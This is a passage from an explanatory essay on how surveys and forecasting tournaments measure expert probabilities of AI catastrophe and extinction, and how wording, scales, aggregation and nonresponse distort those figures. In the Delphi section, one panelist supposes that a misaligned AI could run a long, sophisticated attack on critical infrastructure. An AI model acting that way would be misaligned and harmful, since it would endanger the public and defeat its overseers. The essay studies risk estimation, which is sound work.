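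Readers can also mistake the 21.5%, an average of the experts' probabilities, for a share of the experts. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) had a headline saying that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, though the question was about the harm such capabilities would do. The summary under the headline was closer, since it gave a 20% chance of something catastrophic. The project's own results page, MIT's *Severity & Concern*, can mislead readers in the same way because it describes the bars for each risk as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Every expert spread 100 points across all five levels instead of choosing one.

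### Disagreement in the tails

Saeri and colleagues found that panelists disagreed about severity most at the extreme ends of the distribution. Most panelists' expected severity was close to "substantial", but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and the welfare of AI systems than about risks such as cybercrime, for which people can use past losses as a starting point.

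The published intervals give a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. A 95% interval here shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not the range of their answers, but a wide interval from a large group means that the answers were far apart. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities answered, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, some answers must have been very high. For example, if 96 panelists answered 8.5% and 24 answered 73.5%, the average would be 21.5%, even though nobody gave an answer near it. The researchers have released their data, so anyone can check the real pattern.

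The panelists' comments show the reasons for some of these differences. On misaligned AI, some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own and that any harm comes from human values built into them. Another panelist expected AI by 2030 to finish engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and concluded that a misaligned system could run a long, sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure. The panelists still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method reveals such disagreements without resolving them, and suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design or carry out a study together.

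In a separate question, every panelist was asked to name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth in concern but twentieth in expected severity. One reason may be that everyone answered the question about concern, while only people with relevant knowledge scored severity. Panelists may also have cared about things that the ten kinds of harm don't cover. This gap is a reason for studies of optimists and pessimists to ask about worry and expected harm separately.

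### Are the harms at one level equally bad?

The top level begins at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If those are equally bad, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. But one death matches a loss of $1 million at the bottom of level 3, and a million deaths match a loss of $10 billion at the top of level 4, which is $10,000 per death. Few people would accept all three values, but the panelists didn't have to, because they could think about whichever kind of harm came to mind first.

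Democratic collapse is even harder to place on the scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say they needed some scale to compare such different risks and adapted the best one available. They think settling the scale properly would take a separate Delphi study, in which experts agree on it before anyone uses it to score risks. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it doesn't justify treating 21.5% as the chance of a million deaths, because that figure includes every route to the top level. The published averages don't show how much of it comes from deaths.

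One panelist showed how easily financial losses alone can reach the top of the scale. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That counts as catastrophic harm, though the panelist thought it could happen on the way to a flourishing future. The scale also labels this level "economic collapse", which hardly describes a year of unemployment in one well-paid profession, so panelists would answer differently depending on whether they went by the label or the dollar figure.

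The bands for money also have a gap. Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level, as the same panelist pointed out. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but some of the six experts who tested the survey said this was too low, and existing estimates already put some yearly losses above it. The researchers then raised the threshold without extending level 4. They judged that a sixth level would make the survey harder without making it much more precise, but they could have closed the gap without one by extending level 4 to $100 billion. The bands for deaths have no gap, although level 4 covers everything from 100 deaths to a million.

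Even the higher threshold may not exclude ordinary losses. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls it "deliberately high", yet some panelists wrote that fraud and cyberattacks involving AI had already passed it. They put the threshold at $20 billion a year, which isn't on the scale but adds up to $100 billion over five years. They seem to have added up many small losses, while others may have pictured one enormous event. If everyone had counted the way these panelists did, the average for weapons and cyberattacks should have been close to 100%, but it was 21%. Whoever writes a question about money has to specify whether losses add up over the period.

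This also weakens the comparison with other industries on the project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite US government guidelines for dam safety as one such framework. A 10% chance that a dam bursts and drowns people in the town below would surely be intolerable, but it is much less obvious that a 10% chance of online fraud adding up to $100 billion over five years would be.

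Another question is what to compare the harm with. When Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, announced it on an online forum, Vasco Grilo asked in the comments how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks but only become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) gives the chance of catastrophe from each risk but no figure for a world without AI, and the survey didn't ask for one.

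A panelist had raised the same problem with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate how well certain patients' kidneys work, so those patients are less likely to get transplants, and some die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, it isn't clear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula. The simplest remedy is to ask for two probabilities. Someone who gives a 30% chance of $100 billion in cybercrime losses with advanced AI, and 25% without it, thinks AI raises the risk by five percentage points. If she were asked only for the first number, she would look much more pessimistic about AI than she is.

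Finally, the scale stops at 5, so a million deaths scores the same as the end of humanity, which would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths. The ten kinds of harm also leave out harm to AI systems. One panelist who rated the welfare of AI systems was more than 99.999% sure that the risk would come to nothing, but thought that otherwise the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Even if that outcome scored 5, the expected severity would be at most 1.00004, however bad the suffering. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low scores to mean that it doesn't matter.

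### Catastrophe by 2030 and extinction by 2100

The panel's 21.5% isn't directly comparable with a P(doom) because the ceiling is this low. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting study in which a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths. That is about a tenth of the world's population, which is also Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. Forecasters in the tournament put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, and the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

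The panel's figure is at least 60 times the tournament's for the same year, but this doesn't show that the panel was 60 times as pessimistic. The tournament's question required 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses didn't count. The respondents also differed, and Saeri and colleagues say that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They still describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, and cite a forecasting question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. This is weak support, because 2% and 20% would be consistent by that standard, and the forecasting question requires a thousandth as many deaths as the panel's but twice the financial loss.

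Adjusting for the time period doesn't make the estimates comparable. If the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities stayed at 21.5% in each of the fifteen five-year periods between 2025 and 2100, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 97%. That is close to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but the 97% refers to a different event, one that humanity could suffer several times and still recover from.

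A person can consistently combine almost any answer to one question with almost any answer to the other. The exception is that neither answer can be lower than their estimate for extinction by 2030, which would count as both a catastrophe by 2030 and an extinction by 2100. Suppose Tomás, an insurer, expects AI-assisted fraud to cost well over $100 billion by 2030 but thinks extinction is close to impossible. Ingrid, an engineer, expects AI to do little harm until someone builds a superhuman system, probably in the 2040s, which she thinks could easily cause human extinction.

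| Probability | Tomás | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from AI by 2030 | 60% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophic harm from AI by 2100 | 99% | 70% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.1% | 50% |

In the Delphi study, Tomás would be among the most pessimistic panelists and Ingrid among the most optimistic. With a 10% cut-off for extinction by 2100, however, Ingrid is the pessimist and Tomás the optimist. Each person's answers are consistent, because their probabilities never fall when the period gets longer or the harm gets smaller. A later date could again change who counts as a pessimist, since some skeptics who think extinction unlikely this century give it a much higher chance over the next thousand years.

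A researcher who wants to compare people like these should ask all four questions and define the catastrophe by deaths alone. Otherwise, a large financial loss could count the same as a million deaths.

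## Asking for a probability

Tomás and Ingrid are easy to compare because both gave numbers for the same four events. Verbal descriptions would have hidden most of the difference between them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the host Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that someone who calls AI risk "high" might mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, or 80%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on his own argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) for a similar reason. He thought they would express his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

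Asking people how concerned they are leaves it unclear how likely they think a scenario is. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers about eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that these answers don't show whether people thought the scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

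A probability separates the two. The question must specify an outcome, a date and an assumed policy, as a definition of optimism must. The result also depends on the answer format and the statistic used to summarise the answers. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, often giving random groups different versions of a question to see how much the wording matters. The latest survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 survey, which produced the 5% median cited in the first section, is still the largest, but its estimates are three years old.

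### The outcome

Each respondent in 2023 got one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in what caused the outcome and whether there was a time limit:

| Question | Words before the outcome | Words after it | Answers | Median | Mean |
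|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "future AI advances causing" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Of the two questions without a time limit, the loss-of-control question had a mean answer 3.2 percentage points higher than the plain question's. The order should be reversed, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the plain one.

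Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Some people may also have read the question as asking how likely the disaster would be if humans did lose control, and that probability is higher.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. In the loss-of-control version, 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, while fewer than half did in the other versions. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people give the higher answer.

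Forecasts of nearly the same event can differ by decades depending on how the question describes it. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people who got the occupations question had first thought about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

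The word "disempowerment" causes a different problem. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, and permanent rule by machines over living humans a 9% chance, should answer 10%. But the headlines in January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, were all variations on researchers giving a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in 2025 to answer critics, Grace says the broader wording was deliberate, because the survey was about anything that would effectively end humanity. Two separate questions would have shown how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace admits that nobody knows, and says respondents' written comments suggest the share may be low.

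The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, defined its terms much more carefully. Its research director, Ezra Karger, told 80,000 Hours that earlier definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. His team spent about six months on the wording and gave forecasters about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Forecasters have time to read that much in a tournament lasting months, but people taking a 15-minute survey hardly do. AI Impacts uses a simpler check, asking a few people to take its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. This can reveal misreadings before the survey goes to thousands of people.

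### The date

The plain question has no time limit, so its answers should be higher than those for the next 100 years. The mean was 16.2% for the plain question and 14.4% for the next 100 years. Taken literally, these figures imply that the researchers thought almost nine tenths of the danger would come within a century.

That would fit the common view that the danger arrives with superhuman AI. But the answers would look much the same if respondents had barely noticed the time limit. Since nobody answered both questions, the survey results don't show which explanation is right. It would help to ask each person about several dates, as the tournament did with 2030, 2050 and 2100. Someone who gives the same probability for all three either expects the danger to be over by 2030 or isn't paying attention to the dates, and a follow-up question can show which.

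A researcher can also fix the probability and ask for the date. AI Impacts gave half its respondents a set of years and asked how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by each year. It gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked when each would be reached. People who received the years put the 50% point 34 years away, and people who received the probabilities put it 17 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, had already reported that respondents did not treat the two forms of the question as equivalent, although logically they are. It averaged the results from the two forms because neither is known to be more accurate.

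If the same thing happens with extinction, "How likely is extinction by 2060?" will make people look more optimistic than "When will the chance of extinction reach 10%?"

### What the question assumes

None of the three extinction questions mentions policy, so respondents had to decide for themselves what governments and companies would do. Suppose Hana thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if governments do nothing and 2% if they regulate AI strictly. She is 90% sure they will regulate it strictly, so her overall answer is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Joel also answers 6.8%, but he thinks regulation would make no difference. If the question had assumed that governments do nothing, Hana would have said 50% and Joel 6.8%.

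Her 6.8% is a good forecast, but it is low only because she expects strict rules. A government therefore can't use it to decide whether to regulate, and quoting it as a reason to worry less would be a mistake. The Delphi study's two scenarios reduce this problem.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to other assumptions. In 2023 AI Impacts invited him and about 20,000 other researchers to take its survey, and he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts' name for machines that outperform people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer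 to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

He is right about one important question, in which almost everyone in the survey had to assume that this kind of AI will exist and then divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But the three questions in the table don't require that assumption, so someone who thinks such machines are impossible, and that lesser AI couldn't end humanity, can answer 0%.

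The assumption did not seem to raise the estimates either. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%, well below the means of 14.4% to 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment. This is odd, because "extremely bad" should include both. The most likely explanation is that people who have to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes think about the good ones too, while people asked only about extinction are not prompted to. So the comparison counts against Dietterich's specific complaint but gives some support to his broader one, that questions focused on catastrophe encourage alarming answers.

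The two formats also show opposite trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the plain extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Grace replied to Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the FAQ she adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She also argues that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't show that the wording is neutral. AI Impacts could test that by asking a random group about extinction and the best possible outcomes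 together.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is reasonable, but specifying a mechanism might not lower the estimates. Estimates were highest for the loss-of-control question, which came closest to specifying one.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and pointed out that nobody had asked them to justify their predictions. The tournament did ask for reasons, and its participants wrote more than five million words. Those reasons show why the participants disagreed, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

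Another way to encourage care is to divide the question into steps. Carlsmith made his own estimate this way. He gave a probability to each premise of an argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, then multiplied the probabilities. He warned that the result may depend too much on the number of premises, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives each premise 80% gets 26% if the argument is divided into six premises, but 17% if the same argument is divided into eight. The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if a premise were false. In May 2022 Carlsmith put his overall probability above 10%.

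### Percentages and odds

The biggest effect of wording appeared in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

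| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters is small by comparison. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

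The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples made the difference. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may think of extinction as another rare event, whatever the answer format. The institute could test this by giving one group the same examples as percentages, and another group the "1 in X" format with common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

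Research suggests that the format of a probability itself somewhat affects how people read it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) says that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". If 1 in 1,000 sounds like a serious danger and 0.1% sounds like almost nothing, a person who wants to say "almost nothing" will choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But this effect alone can hardly explain a factor of 600,000.

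Critics have used the result to argue that AI researchers who answer 5% may mean something like 0.0001%. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone with an estimate that low who felt they had to enter a whole number would surely choose 0 or 1. Many researchers gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they were also trying to express tiny numbers. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared in only one study, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI also gave estimates similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of researchers who hadn't.

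Her point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it became 1 in 15 million. Many of them probably made up a number to suit the question, rather than rounding up a tiny number they already had in mind. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much. Even a factor one hundredth as large as the one found for AI would reduce the experts' 3% to 1 in 200,000.

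A very low answer can be as careless as a high one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculation of a tiny probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is wrong, the total chance is at least 1 in 100,000, or 300 times the original figure. To justify an answer as low as 1 in 30 million, a person needs to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning, and few of the college graduates can have been that sure.

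Karger told 80,000 Hours that most evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%, so it offers little guidance on very low probabilities. In *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a commenter on the institute's plans favoured asking people for comparisons, such as whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than some familiar event. A survey could also restate each answer as odds and as a comparison with a familiar risk, then let the respondent revise it. Someone who typed 2% would see "1 in 50, about 6,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning".

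Another mistake is to confuse a probability with an expected share. Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a probability and corrected it after criticism. The difference matters because someone who is certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she sees no chance that most will.

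### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much a person knows. In May 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a proposal to ask for a lower and an upper value as well. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the proposal with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

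Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that the next roll will be a star. Lohn calls this the belief. Up to four faces could have stars, since only two are definitely blank, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

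The same method works for a catastrophe. An expert divides 100% into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn leaves out ignorance and calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N).

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
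| An expert who claims no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts have a P(doom) of 25%, but the one who knows almost nothing should be much more willing to change her mind. Lohn applies this distinction to the concerned and skeptical groups in a Forecasting Research Institute study, which put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and 0.1% respectively. He shows that both groups could have had a belief of 0.05%. They would then agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for their beliefs. The reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs differed too.

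The extra numbers could therefore help two people find out what they disagree about. They might also let someone who thinks there is little evidence either way say so, instead of giving a percentage that suggests they know more than they do.

But there are at least two ways to convert the three numbers into a probability, and neither is obviously right. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, so it gives the expert who knows almost nothing a probability of 25%, based only on the 0.4% she claims to know. If she instead divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, her probability would be 49.9%. For the die, this second method gives 5/12 instead of 1/3.

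Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines two independent experts, one 15% and the other 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%. The combined belief therefore ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst uses.

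Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. Probabilities are also easier to check. A forecaster who gives 90% to things that rarely happen is doing badly, but a range from 0.1% to 99.7% is consistent with almost any record. A government given two values would also still have to choose between policies, so it would need something like Hurwicz's optimism-pessimism coefficient, which people would also disagree about.

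These are strong reasons not to replace probabilities, and Lohn doesn't recommend doing so. He wants policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it. The two extra questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would be useful even if nobody combined them with Dempster's rule.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five people put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is 23.2%.

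Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, they convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. They multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, which is about 0.065, and convert the result back into a probability of about 6.1%. Changing only the most extreme answers shows how differently the three statistics behave:

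| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 30 million, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 0.8% |

The median describes a typical respondent and doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are. It would still be 5% if the two highest answers were both 99%. The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to have the right probability, but it depends heavily on high answers. The 90% answer contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points.

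The geometric mean of odds treats new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the combined odds too, which isn't true of the mean. For experts who have studied the same evidence, Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling, which gives the geometric mean of odds when the experts have equal weight and claim no ignorance. But one tiny answer can greatly lower the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. If only the least worried of the five switched from percentages to "1 in X", and their answer became as extreme as the college graduates' answers, the combined estimate would fall from 6.1% to 0.8%.

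Real forecasts have the same problem. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares ways of summarising the tournament's forecasts for four extinction risks, one of them AI. Between 3% and 6% of the forecasts for each risk were zeros, mostly from superforecasters, so the comparison leaves them out. Even so, the highest summary was 12 times the lowest for one risk and 179 times the lowest for another. Leaving out the zeros also tilts the summaries towards pessimism, because it removes the most optimistic forecasts.

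A journalist could use the answers to the 2023 survey's plain question to report that the typical AI researcher gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, or that AI researchers give it a 16% chance on average. Both reports would be accurate.

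## Choosing whose views to measure

The 5% median and the 16% mean reflect only the people who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Roughly one in seven of those invited did, and nobody knows what the others would have said. Even if everyone had responded, the survey would have measured only the views of AI researchers, and other groups give very different answers to the same question.

### Four kinds of respondent

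AI researchers know how current systems work and how quickly they have improved. Most surveys find them through the author lists of leading conferences, although a University College London survey searched the research literature more broadly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives reasons both to doubt and to trust their forecasts. A long study found that crude statistical extrapolation predicted events better than political experts did. But progress in many technical fields, such as computer hardware and solar energy, has been regular enough for experts to use the pattern. Forecasting extinction also requires judging how governments and companies would react to a dangerous system, which a career in computer vision doesn't teach. Some researchers who become very worried leave the companies that build AI, as Jacob Coxon did, so a survey of the remaining staff would miss them.

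AI safety specialists have spent the most time studying AI risk, but many of them chose the job because they were already worried. A survey of specialists would therefore probably find high estimates of the risk even if the arguments for it were weak. Their estimates could still be right, since strong evidence of danger would also draw people into the field. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying people when they start training in AI safety and again a few years later, including those who have left.

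Superforecasters have proved that they can predict some things well. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, and others by doing well on a public forecasting site. Their record is mainly on short-term political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to write up the AI results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. They are also a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so the opinions of 88 superforecasters aren't fully independent.

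The general public knows the least about how AI works, but its votes affect how governments regulate AI. The public is also the easiest group to sample properly, because pollsters can compare respondents with census figures for age, sex and education, whereas no census of AI researchers exists.

The public is the obvious group to ask for a forecast of how voters will react to AI. But no group has a record of being right about the probability of extinction, so a researcher should report several groups' estimates separately.

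### Who replies

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 AI researchers, or 20%, are concerned about extinction, and all 10,000 receive a survey. The concerned researchers find the subject important, so 30% of them reply, compared with only 10% of the other 8,000. That gives 600 replies from concerned researchers and 800 from the rest. Concerned researchers then make up 43% of the 1,400 replies, more than twice their true share.

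A larger survey wouldn't help, because the answer would still be 43%. With 1,400 replies, the usual margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the result would look precise. With 100,000 researchers, the margin would shrink to less than one point.

The effect is easiest to calculate in odds. There is one concerned researcher for every four others, so the odds are 0.25. Concerned researchers reply three times as often, which raises the odds among respondents to 0.75, or a share of 43%. Anyone who knew the ratio of the response rates could divide the odds by three and recover the true share of 20%. But the people running a survey normally don't know that ratio, and without any assumption about the 8,600 people who didn't reply, the true share could be anything from 6% to 92%.

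Differences between those who answer a survey and those who don't can bias the results in either direction. The 2023 survey overstated concern if many people declined it for the same reasons as Thomas Dietterich, but understated it if worried researchers were too busy to answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2014 survey in which specialists in theoretical AI were both more likely to reply and more likely to be concerned about AI's negative effects.

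A researcher can look for such bias in several ways:

| Check | Sign of bias | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare those who replied with everyone invited, by seniority, citations, employer and country | some kinds of researcher reply more often | differences of opinion among similar people |
| Compare early replies with those that came after reminders | the late answers are more or less worried | people who never reply |
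| Pay a random sample of non-respondents to answer one question | their answers differ from the original replies | those who still refuse |
| Mention AI risk in a random half of the invitations | the two halves give different answers | bias common to both halves |
| Compare the first answers of people who drop out with those of people who finish | one side drops out more often | people who never joined |

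Paying non-respondents to answer is expensive, but it gives the most direct evidence. In the example, 1,400 of the 8,600 non-respondents (16%) are concerned, compared with 43% of respondents. Answers from a random sample of a few hundred non-respondents would make this gap obvious. Weighting the two figures by the size of each group gives 0.14 × 43% + 0.86 × 16%, or about 20% of everyone surveyed.

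It is easier to compare the people who replied with those invited, then reweight the answers to correct for the differences. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for LEAP. According to Murphy and colleagues, 96 of the 881 policy specialists on the institute's lists took part, but only 57 of the 1,640 people from industry. Reweighting the answers to match the observable characteristics of the original lists left the main conclusions unchanged. However, reweighting may not correct for differences the institute couldn't observe. It wouldn't correct the 43% in the example if concerned and unconcerned researchers had the same jobs, ages and citation counts.

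### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge of the subject with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce a shared estimate. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

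The institute recruited the experts through universities, laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It then chose the best qualified from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably weren't typical of their professions.

The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, they read another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations.

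It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the question is about extinction by 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave their own estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of other people's answers earned the highest scores. This gave participants a reason to understand their opponents, but it couldn't reward anyone for being right about extinction.

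These were the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
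| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 was only eight times as high. 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so recruiting a few different experts could have noticeably changed their 3% estimate for 2100.

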